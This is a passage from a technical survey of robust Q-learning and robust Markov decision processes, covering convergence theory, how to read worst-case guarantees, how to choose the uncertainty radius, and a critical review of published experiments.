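Without the discount factor γ, the contraction proof fails at its last step. Two tables that differ by at most d still differ by at most d after a sweep, but the difference need not shrink. For example, adding 5 to every entry of a table adds 5 to every entry of the result. The equation therefore can't have a unique solution, since adding a constant to any solution gives another. This is harmless for choosing actions because the constant doesn't change their ranking.

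Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure the distance between tables with a semi-norm, which is zero when two tables differ only by a constant. The simplest such measure is the gap between the largest and smallest entries of the difference. Suppose state A leads back to A with probability 0.9 and state B leads to A with probability 0.2, and otherwise the next state is B. If the values of A and B differ by 1 and there are no rewards, they differ by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 after a sweep. The difference shrinks because the next states mix, whereas in discounted problems the discount factor shrinks it.

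This gap doesn't always shrink in one sweep, because two states may have no next state in common. Xu and colleagues use a semi-norm based on the differences that could remain after k more transitions, under any sequence of policies and models, scaled up by α^(−k) for some α below 1. A difference that will take several transitions to shrink therefore starts with more weight, and loses a factor of 1/α with each transition. They conclude that the robust operator is a contraction in a semi-norm built this way, with a factor γ_H below 1.

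The difficult step is to show that the differences shrink under long sequences of changing models. Checking each model separately is not enough, because a product of different matrices can grow even if applying any one of them repeatedly would shrink everything. Xu and colleagues rely on a separate lemma for this step, and the rest of their analysis depends on it.

Their Q-learning algorithm uses a simulator and updates every pair in each round. One next state per pair is enough for contamination sets, while total variation and Wasserstein sets need the truncated multilevel estimator. After each round, the learner subtracts the entry of one fixed pair from the whole table, which keeps the arbitrary constant from drifting. With step sizes proportional to 1/t, the number of samples sufficient for an accuracy of ε is of the order of

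|S||A| t_mix² / (ε² (1 − γ_H)²)

with additional logarithmic factors for total variation and Wasserstein sets. Here t_mix is the longest mixing time under any policy and any model in the set. The dependence on ε is the same as in the best discounted bounds, and earlier analyses of Q-learning for this problem had given only limit theorems.

The main assumption is that, for every policy and every model in the set, the process can get from any state to any other and does not move in a fixed cycle. The running example violates this because the process never leaves the good state. For contamination sets with R below 1, checking the nominal model is enough, because the adversary keeps a share 1 − R of every nominal transition probability and can only add new transitions. A total variation adversary can also remove transitions. If the only transition out of a state has probability 0.1, a radius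 of 0.1 lets the adversary remove it, and the theorem no longer applies.

Users also can't turn the bound into a number of samples, because the theorem shows that γ_H is below 1 without giving its value. If γ_H were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the bound would be a hundred times larger.

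## What does the best worst-case policy guarantee in deployment?

Suppose learning has finished, the table contains the exact optimal robust values, and the user runs the greedy policy in a real environment. If the environment's transition model belongs to the uncertainty set, the policy's expected discounted reward is at least its robust value, because the robust value is the minimum over all models in the set. If the model lies outside the set, the theorem gives no bound.

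The safe action in the running example has only one outcome, so a smaller uncertainty set shows this better. With a total variation radius of 0.05, the adversary can lower the risky action's chance of reaching the good state from 0.9 to 0.85. The risky entry is then 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65, which beats the safe action's 7.2, so the optimal robust policy chooses the risky action. If the chance in deployment is 0.87, the policy earns 7.83 on average, and the bound of 7.65 holds. If the chance is 0.7, the policy earns only 6.3, which is below the bound, even though the learner's table is the same in both cases.

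The bound holds if the set contains the deployed model, but it can also hold if the model is outside the set. For example, a chance of 0.97 is outside the set because it is more than 0.05 away from 0.9, but it raises the average to 8.73.

### Averages and single runs

The bound applies to the average over runs, not to each run. A run of the risky policy earns 9 if it reaches the good state and 0 otherwise. Under the worst model in the set, 15% of runs earn 0, which brings the average to 7.65.

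If the user knows the most that a run can earn, the bound also limits how often bad runs occur. Let this maximum be M and the robust value V. The probability that a run earns c or less is then at most

(M − V) / (M − c)

With M = 9, V = 7.65 and c = 0, the limit is 0.15, exactly the failure rate under the worst model. When M is far above V, the limit is too loose to be useful. A user who can't accept a 15% chance of earning nothing needs a different objective, because the robust objective allows that risk whenever the worst-case average is high enough.

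### Why an unfinished table gives no bound

In practice the learner stops early, and some entries are then too high. Suppose the total variation radius is again 0.2 and the learner redirects good outcomes with exactly the right probability, as Jiao and Li's method does in the limit. Its targets for the risky action are 9 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. After 100 updates with step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, its entry for that action is above the correct value of 6.3 nearly half the time. In about one run in a hundred, the entry is above 7.2, so the learner prefers the risky action and overstates its worst-case value by at least 0.9.

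An exact test for a lower bound does exist. Let v(s) be the largest entry of the learned table in state s, and let π be the greedy policy. If every state satisfies

v(s) ≤ r(s, π(s)) + γ × (worst-case expectation of v at the next state)

then v is nowhere above the robust value of π. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly can only raise the values, and they converge to the policy's robust value. Grand-Clément uses this inequality to define the robust values of a policy as the largest ones that satisfy it. If rewards are never negative, every table that exact robust value iteration produces from a start of zeros passes the test, so a planner can stop at any time and still have a valid bound.

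A Q-learner's table may fail the test, and the learner cannot run the test exactly because it can only estimate the worst-case expectation. The plug-in estimate is too high on average, so a table that should fail could pass a test that uses this estimate.

If the user can prove that no entry is off by more than ε, subtracting (1 + γ)ε / (1 − γ) from v makes v pass in every state. At γ = 0.9 this is 19ε, so if the table is accurate to within 0.1, the guaranteed values are 1.9 below the stated ones. A limit theorem does not provide such an ε for any finite number of updates.

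### Choosing the radius

Convergence does not validate the radius. Liu and colleagues call it an exogenous variable, which the user fixes before the algorithm starts. Here is what the running example gives for four total variation radii around the risky transition:

| Radius | Optimal robust policy | Guaranteed average | Average under the nominal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | risky | 7.65 | 8.10 |
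| 0.099 | risky | 7.21 | 8.10 |
| 0.101 | safe | 7.20 | 7.20 |
| 0.2 | safe | 7.20 | 7.20 |

A convergent algorithm finds the right policy for each row, but the user has to decide which row fits the real environment.

Data can help most directly when the samples come from the deployment environment and the only doubt comes from their limited number. The user can then center the set on the observed frequencies and make it large enough to contain the true model with a chosen probability. Grand-Clément's notes include an exercise to show that the policy achieves its robust value with at least that probability.

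For an action with two outcomes and n independent samples, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true probability is within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the observed frequency with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose 90% of the samples led to the good state and δ is 0.05. With 100 samples the radius is 0.136, the risky entry is 6.88, and the safe action wins. With 1,000 samples the radius is 0.043, the entry is 7.71, and the risky action wins. If the bound has to hold for 10,000 such actions at once, dividing δ by 10,000 is enough, and this raises the radius for 100 samples to 0.25.

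*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) proves guarantees of this kind for a broad range of distances and for both finite and continuous problems. With a suitably chosen radius, the robust value bounds the policy's true performance with high probability. As the data grow and the radius shrinks, the robust value and the true performance both converge to the best achievable value. Planning directly with the observed frequencies does not have this guarantee. In the example, about 45% of 100-sample data sets show the good state more than 90 times, and a plan based on any of these overstates what the risky action will earn.

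Other researchers try to get a higher guaranteed return from the same data. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) looks for the sets that guarantee the most at a given confidence. The choice of set matters because only overestimating the good state's chance does harm here, and guarding against that error alone reduces the radius for 100 samples from 0.136 to 0.122. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) also tests Bayesian sets, which combine the data with a prior belief about the transitions. These sets depend on the prior being reasonable, and the experiments build each one from only 20 models drawn from the resulting distribution, which can describe a 95% set only roughly.

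If the guaranteed return is too low, the user can gather more data or keep the existing policy instead of deploying the new one (*Beyond Confidence Regions*, 2019).

All these methods need samples that represent the deployed environment. Ramani splits the loss in a different environment into a statistical part, which normally vanishes with more data, and a part due to the mismatch, which remains. Robust Q-learning mainly addresses the mismatch. Its uncertainty set is centered on the true training environment, and the radius covers a later shift. Collecting more training samples does not help estimate how large that shift will be.

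Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the shift from past data sets collected in different environments. For example, a company could measure the distance between the transition probabilities in the training market and those in each of its other markets, then use the largest distance as the radius. If the next market is drawn in the same way as m earlier ones, the chance that it lies farther away than all of them is at most 1/(m + 1). This bound is 20% for four markets and 5% for nineteen, ignoring errors in the measured distances. It doesn't apply if the company is entering a new kind of market.

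### Outcomes that never occur in training

Increasing the KL radius does not protect against a bad state that has zero probability in the nominal model, because the adversary cannot raise a probability of zero. If the nominal probability is 0.001, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary raise it to about 0.037.

The safe action never leads to the bad state under the nominal model, so its entry is 7.2 for every KL set. If it leads there one time in five in deployment, its average return is 0.9 × 0.8 × 8 = 5.76, and the guarantee of 7.2 fails. Total variation and contamination sets can include this transition if the user allows uncertainty at the safe action, but they only cover transitions to states already in the table.

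This is in tension with one of the reasons Liu and colleagues give for robust learning, that simulators leave out parts of the real environment. If the simulator leaves out an outcome entirely, their KL set does too. But some transitions have zero probability because they are physically impossible, and Wang and colleagues argue in their paper on variance reduction that the adversary should not be able to violate such constraints. A total variation set could make a robot plan for the possibility of passing through a wall. Whether to allow new transitions therefore depends on why they are missing, which can't be determined from the samples alone.

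At the other extreme, a large KL radius makes the nominal probabilities irrelevant as long as they are positive. Putting all the probability on a next state with nominal probability p produces a divergence of ln(1/p). That is why the risky action's worst-case value fell to 0 at a radius of ln 10, about 2.3. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on KL sets, state the general result. If the radius is at least ln(1/p_min), the robust equation becomes

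Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the minimum of max_b Q(s′, b) over all s′ with positive nominal probability)

This is called worst-path reinforcement learning. An action that fails one time in ten gets the same value as one that fails one time in a million, if the failures are equally bad and the radius is at least ln(1,000,000), about 13.8.

The collapse happens at a smaller radius for state-action pairs whose worst outcome is common. If the bad state had a nominal probability of 0.5, a radius of 0.69 would be enough. Liu and colleagues used a radius of 1 in their experiments, which lets an adversary move all the probability of eleven equally likely outcomes onto five of them.

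With fixed rewards, the worst-path policy's value is a lower bound on the return of every run that contains only transitions possible under the nominal model. Smaller uncertainty sets don't give this guarantee. However, the policy avoids any action with a sufficiently bad possible outcome, even if that outcome is very unlikely.

### Worst cases that cannot happen together

A rectangular set can be too cautious even if the range of probabilities at each state-action pair is exactly right. Suppose a plan has two risky steps, and both must succeed to reach a state worth 10. Each step normally succeeds with probability 0.9. Wet weather lowers the first probability to 0.7, and dry weather lowers the second to 0.7. In either kind of weather, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and is worth 0.81 × 6.3 = 5.10 after discounting. The rectangular adversary can make the weather wet for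 the first step and dry for the second, which lowers the probability to 0.49 and the value to 3.97. An alternative worth 4.5 would then look better than the plan, although it is worse in either kind of weather.

The gap can grow with the length of the plan. If a plan has ten such steps and at most one can go bad, it succeeds with probability at least 0.27, but the rectangular worst case is 0.7^10, or about 0.03.

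The rectangular bound is still valid in these examples, but the user loses performance when the low value leads the learner to reject a good plan.

In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, one of two actions leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, but nobody knows which is which. Both states lead back to the start. If the adversary may choose separately for each action, it sends both to the bad state, and every policy has a robust value of 0. If the uncertainty set contains only the two real possibilities, choosing at random on every visit guarantees an average discounted return of 2.37 at γ = 0.9. Choosing at random once and then sticking with whichever action leads to the good state guarantees 4.29.

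Less conservative sets can therefore give much higher guarantees for the same environment. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* studies sets with one budget for the total deviation instead of a separate budget for each state, so the adversary cannot make every transition as bad as possible at once. Evaluating a policy is intractable for general non-rectangular sets, but the paper compares using a single small budget to a knapsack problem with a small budget, which is much easier to solve.

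The higher guarantees need stronger assumptions. The guarantee of 4.29 holds only if the two actions keep their roles throughout. If they could swap between visits, the first observation would be useless, and random choice, which guarantees 2.37, would again be the best option. The policy that guarantees 4.29 also has to remember its first try, which a Q table can't store. A single budget for the total deviation fails if one common cause, such as a fault in every sensor, disturbs many transitions at once. A rectangular set covers that case as long as each disturbance stays within its own limit. Users who don't know how the disturbances are related therefore have good reason to accept its more conservative guarantee.

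### Rewards, hidden states and changing conditions

The bound can also fail when the transition probabilities are correct but the rewards are not. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018), like many papers on the subject, assumes that the rewards are known. If the real reward in the middling state is 0.7 per step instead of 0.8, the safe policy's return is 6.3 instead of the guaranteed 7.2. Overstating every reward by d overstates the return by d/(1 − γ), which is 10d at γ = 0.9.

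The KL balls that Liu and colleagues put around the reward distributions cover some of these errors, but their adversary can only reweight rewards that occur in training. If the reward in a state is always 0.8 in training, the ball doesn't cover a drop to 0.7. No uncertainty set of this kind helps if the reward measures the wrong thing, such as clicks when the user cares about satisfaction.

Hidden influences are harder to spot. Suppose the risky action always succeeds on dry days and succeeds half the time on wet days, and a random one in five training days was wet. A learner that cannot see the weather finds an average success rate of 0.9. With a radius of 0.05, it chooses the risky action and guarantees an average return of 7.65. In a long wet season, the success rate is 0.5 and the average return is 4.5. The training average was correct, but success depends on the weather, which is missing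 from the state. With a hidden influence, the bound holds only if the next-state probabilities stay within the uncertainty set after any sequence of observed states and actions.

The guarantee can hold even if the environment changes over time. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* allows the transition model to change at every step, provided it stays in the set. The same holds for other rectangular sets in discounted problems, because an adversary gains nothing there by changing the model at every step. The bound also covers an environment that reacts to the policy, such as customers who adapt to a pricing rule, if their reactions keep the model in the set. But slow change can eventually move the model outside the set. If the risky action's chance of success falls by 0.01 a month, a set with radius 0.05 no longer contains the true model after the fifth month. The policy doesn't change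 when the guarantee stops holding, so the user has to keep measuring the transitions after deployment to detect this.

### The price of the guarantee

At a radius of 0.2, the robust policy chooses the safe action and gives up 0.9 of average reward if the environment hasn't changed. The usual objection is that this is a lot to give up for protection against a shift that may never happen. Suppose the user believes that the fully shifted model applies with probability w and the nominal one otherwise. The risky action then earns 8.1 − 1.8w on average, which is more than the safe action's 7.2 if w is below one half, so a user who thinks the shift is less likely than not would do better on average with the ordinary policy.

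The best argument for worst-case planning is that users often have no basis for choosing w. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* calls this Knightian uncertainty, which means that the probabilities are unknown. A robust policy requires only a judgment about which models are possible, and its guarantee holds however likely each of them is. The guarantee matters most when failures are serious or irreversible and the user can't learn from them and try again. Ramani adds that a bound the user can compute helps with other planning, such as setting a budget that depends on the policy's results.

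That defence is weaker for very large sets, because they allow almost anything. Even for a moderate set, the robust objective ignores performance outside the worst case. When the radius rises from 0.099 to 0.101 in the table above, the optimal robust policy switches from the risky action to the safe one. At 0.101 the switch gains 0.009 in the worst case and loses 0.9 under the nominal model. A user who saw both numbers would probably keep the risky action, but a robust Q table contains only the worst-case values. To see the loss, the user has to evaluate both policies under the nominal model.

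## What do experiments show after finite training?

Experiments on robust Q-learning test whether the learned table is close to the robust optimum and whether the policy earns high reward in changed environments. Experimenters can compute the robust optimum by robust value iteration if the problem is small and they know its model. Success on one test does not guarantee success on the other. In the running example with a total variation radius of 0.2, a learner whose risky entry is 0.7 too high still chooses the safe action. But a perfect table for a radius of 0.05 leads to a policy that does badly if the real shift is 0.2.

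### Distance from the computed optimum

The clearest measurement of the table's error comes from Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper on variance reduction. They ran the paper's two algorithms on a four-state problem that is hard for ordinary Q-learning, with discount factors of 0.93 and 0.95 and a KL radius of 0.1. The largest error in the table, averaged over 4,000 repetitions, fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as their theorems predict. But the theorems do not cover this radius. At γ = 0.93, the rarest transition has a probability p_min of about 0.025, which would limit the radius to about 0.001. The large batches in the variance-reduced runs were also far smaller than the theorems prescribe, since the prescribed size includes a factor of 1/p_min³, which is more than 60,000 here. The convergence rate therefore seems to hold well beyond the conditions of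 the proofs, at least on this problem.

The original experiment by Liu and colleagues is harder to interpret. A shop holds up to 10 units of stock and decides each day how many to order. Daily demand is uniform between 0 and 10. Placing an order costs 3, each leftover unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 2. The KL radius was 1 and γ was 0.9. Training stopped when a round changed no entry by more than 0.05. They tried four values of g, and each took between 1,800 and 1,900 rounds. Training used an average of about 3.0 million samples at g = 0.49 and 0.8 million at g = 0.6, though their theorem does not cover g = 0.6.

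A change of 0.05 is weak evidence of convergence here, because the step size after 1,850 rounds is about 1/186, and an entry moves by less than 0.05 whenever its sampled target is within 9.3 of it. After Liu and colleagues averaged the tables over five runs, all four settings gave the same policy. It orders up to 7 units when the stock is 4 or less, whereas the ordinary optimal policy orders up to 8 when the stock is 2 or less. This agreement between settings is reassuring, but they report no comparison with a computed robust table.

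Liang and colleagues computed the optimum for Cliffwalking, a small grid world. They plotted the start state's largest Q entry, averaged over 100 runs, alongside that state's exact robust value. Their three-speed method approached the exact value about as fast as a model-based method by Panaganti and Kalathil, while the multilevel method of Liu and colleagues stayed far from it.

A start-state curve can reach the correct value while other entries are wrong. In the running example, once the learner has valued the safe action correctly, the largest entry of the starting state is 7.2 for any lower value of the risky entry. The comparison with the multilevel method also depends on the step size. Liang and colleagues gave both methods the step size 1/(1 + 0.005t), which in the long run is 20 times as large as the one Liu and colleagues used. Larger steps increase the effect of the extreme targets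 that the multilevel method occasionally produces.

In a second problem, about when to exercise a stock option, Liang and colleagues gave the multilevel method smaller steps because it would otherwise have converged much more slowly. It still needed about 10 million samples, compared with 100,000 for their own method and fewer than 10,000 for the model-based one. The step size therefore doesn't seem to explain the ranking, although it may explain the size of the gap in Cliffwalking.

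### Cliffwalking in stronger wind

In Cliffwalking, a robot crosses a grid beside water. The reward is 5 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the water. At each step, wind moves the robot in a random direction with probability p. Liang and colleagues trained each policy for 3 million steps at p = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, then tested it for 100 episodes at each of five wind probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9. The more robust policies moved up, away from the water, before turning towards the goal, and took longer to reach it. A radius of 1.0 gave the best returns at wind probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, and a radius of 1.5 did best at 0.9.

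These radii are much larger than the tested shifts require. If the wind picks each of the four directions equally often, each unwanted direction has a probability of 0.125 at p = 0.5 and 0.225 at p = 0.9, and the halved χ² divergence between the two models is only about 0.19. With a radius of 1.0, the adversary could raise the probability of one unwanted direction from 0.125 to 0.59. All the tested environments were therefore well inside the set and far from its worst case. The theory guarantees a minimum return in such environments but doesn't predict which radius will earn the most, so the strong performance of 1.0 and 1.5 is an empirical result about this grid.

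The robust policies also beat the ordinary one at p = 0.5, the environment in which all of them had trained. An optimal ordinary policy has the highest expected discounted return there from every starting state, so no robust policy could beat it on that measure. Either ordinary Q-learning had not found the optimal policy, or the test measured something other than expected discounted return. Chance is a less likely explanation with 100 seeds.

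Training and testing may have used different objectives. Training discounted the rewards, but the reported test score is the cumulative return, which often means the undiscounted sum. Suppose a short route reaches the goal on the third step and a long one on the fifth. With discounting, the goal is worth 5 × 0.9² = 4.05 by the short route and 5 × 0.9⁴ = 3.28 by the long one, so the short route is better unless it adds more than 0.77 in expected penalties. Without discounting, the goal is worth 5 by either route, so the route with fewer falls scores higher. An ordinary policy could therefore be optimal for its training objective and still get a lower test score than a policy that falls less often.

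Incomplete training could also contribute. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of test tasks, reports signs that adding noise to rewards during training can improve a standard algorithm's score in an undisturbed environment. Pessimistic targets might have a similar side effect, though that experiment used a neural network on a simulated running robot, not a table of values on a grid world. Computing the ordinary optimal policy for Cliffwalking and scoring it in the same test would show which explanation is right.

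Liang and colleagues also ran Wang and Zou's contamination method with values of R from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best one. It mostly performed like ordinary Q-learning, and sometimes worse at wind probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. They attribute this to excessive conservatism, but the update rule suggests another reason. If every state-action pair has the same R, the term γR min V adds the same amount to every target and can't change the ranking of the actions. The method then ranks actions as ordinary Q-learning would with a discount factor of γ(1 − R), provided the goal state follows the same rule. At R = 0.1 this factor is 0.81 instead of 0.9, which gives distant rewards less weight and favors the short route more.

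### Where the ordinary policy wins

In the stock-option problem, the holder gains when the price falls. Ordinary Q-learning did best when the probability of a price rise was 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, and the robust learner of Liang and colleagues did best at 0.6 and 0.7. Two papers on related robust methods report a similar pattern for their own algorithms. In a five-state simulation in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025), all the robust policies beat the ordinary one once the perturbation exceeded 0.6. In *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), all the robust policies beat the ordinary one when the perturbation was large. In the running example, the advantage also switches from the ordinary policy to the robust one, at a shift of 0.1.

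Liu and colleagues tested their inventory policy by making two neighbouring demand levels more likely than the rest. Over 2,000 runs, the robust policy had lower average costs in the worst cases, when the extra demand fell around 5 to 7 units. The most extreme test raised each level's probability from 0.09 to 0.32, a shift with a KL divergence of about 0.50. That is half the radius, so these tests did not reach the edge of the uncertainty set either. Their adversary can also choose the worst cost and the worst next stock level separately, although a single demand figure determines both, so the policy partly protects against combinations that cannot occur.

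Such results also depend on how the experimenters chose the set. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* suggests training policies for several divergences and comparing them in test environments. This is sensible if the final scores come from other environments. If the same tests are used both to choose the set and to report the final score, the winner's score is too high on average. For example, if nine settings are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise, the best score will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. In Cliffwalking, this selection favoured the contamination method, which still did not win. But the best radius for the three-speed method changed with the wind, so a user who doesn't know the future wind can't choose between a radius of 1.0 and 1.5 from these results.

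### CartPole and LunarLander

Liang and colleagues tested the neural-network version of their method on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a small spacecraft (LunarLander). They disturbed the trained policies by replacing actions with random ones, with a probability of up to 1 in CartPole and 0.6 in LunarLander. They also weakened the force on the cart and cut the spacecraft's engine power by up to 60%. They compared their method with two ordinary methods, DQN and FQI, and two robust ones, RFQI and soft-robust DQN. FQI and RFQI learn from a fixed data set, while the others collect their own experience.

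Averaged over 100 seeds, the new method kept performing well in all the tests. It did about as well as the other robust methods, except for RFQI, which did poorly in LunarLander. The non-robust methods got worse under slight disturbances. These results can help people choose a method for similar tasks, but they are weak evidence for the theory of χ² sets.

The standard CartPole simulation is deterministic, so the current state and action determine the next state. A χ² ball of any radius around such a transition contains only that transition. It therefore excludes the transitions that a weaker force on the cart would produce, and the exact robust Q-table is the same as the ordinary one. The improvement must come from something else in the training procedure, possibly the bias that two-speed training may leave in the dual variable η. If this bias lowers the targets, it could make the network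 cautious in a helpful way, but no convergence theorem explains that effect.

Liang and colleagues also tried to make the comparison with RFQI fair by giving both methods a radius of 0.3, but RFQI's radius is measured in total variation and theirs in the halved χ² divergence. At this radius, a χ² adversary can raise the probability of a bad outcome from 0.01 to about 0.09, whereas a total variation adversary can raise it to 0.31. They also used different training lengths and network update rates for the two tasks, so the results do not show how well one fixed configuration works on a new task.

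### Evidence from other groups

*DR-SAC* (2025), which proposes another robust method, provides a partial check on RFQI. In its experiments, RFQI and FQI did poorly on two control tasks, Pendulum and HalfCheetah, even without disturbance. The paper suggests that methods trained on fixed data may differ in how sensitive they are to the way the data were collected. RFQI's low score in LunarLander might have a similar cause, in which case it would be weak evidence about the choice of uncertainty set. When a fifth of the actions in CartPole were random, *DR-SAC*'s method averaged a reward of 240 and all the others fell below 180. This comparison, too, comes from the paper that proposed the winning method.

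Gu and colleagues built their benchmark because researchers often test robust methods in one-off environments that may suit the proposed algorithm. The benchmark has more than 60 tasks and can disturb the learner's observations, its actions and the environment's response. In-training tests apply the disturbance during both training and testing. Post-training tests apply it only after training, which is the situation robust Q-learning is intended for.

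Two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, performed worse as the disturbances grew, and PPO deteriorated faster when it had trained without them. The benchmark also covers four robust methods, but Gu and colleagues evaluated these only with disturbances that were present during training. OMPO lost much of its performance when gravity and wind varied in a task with a four-legged robot. RSC was steadier than two competitors when an object's position changed together with its height or colour. The benchmark is a suitable test for robust Q-learning, but the published results do not include a robust Q-learning method, nor do they show how the four robust methods perform under disturbances absent from training.

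### Judging a finite run

Most of these tests apply random disturbances or a few fixed shifts, not the worst model in the set. Lu and colleagues, for example, score their toy-problem policies on a single "true" distribution that differs from the one used in training. An average over random shifts can hide a bad worst case. In the running example, if a test draws the shift at random between 0 and 0.2, the risky and safe actions both earn 7.2 on average, although the risky action's worst case is 6.3. When every action in CartPole is random, all policies behave identically, so a test at that extreme cannot distinguish them.

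For a small problem with a known model, a convincing report would include the following:

- The largest error of the table against robust value iteration, and the exact robust value of the learned policy.
- The score of the exactly optimal ordinary policy, with the same discounting as in training. This prevents an undertrained baseline from making robustness look free.
- The number of visits to the least visited pair. After 20 tries of the risky action, about one learner in eight has never seen the bad state. With a KL or χ² set, it still has no evidence of any risk.
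- Results for individual seeds as well as the average. If one run in 20 fails badly, five seeds will miss the problem 77% of the time.
- The divergence of each test environment from the nominal model, with separate returns inside and outside the set. Only the tests inside the set bear on the guarantee.
- The total number of samples, including every simulator draw, and the way the experimenters chose the radius and step sizes. The environments used for tuning should not appear in the final test.

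For large problems, the exact optimum usually cannot be computed, but experimenters can search the set of allowed disturbances for the one that most reduces the learned policy's return. Apart from sampling error, the lowest average return they find is an upper limit on the policy's robust value, because the search may have missed a worse disturbance. Such a search can disprove a claimed minimum return by finding a lower one, but it cannot prove that the policy is robust.
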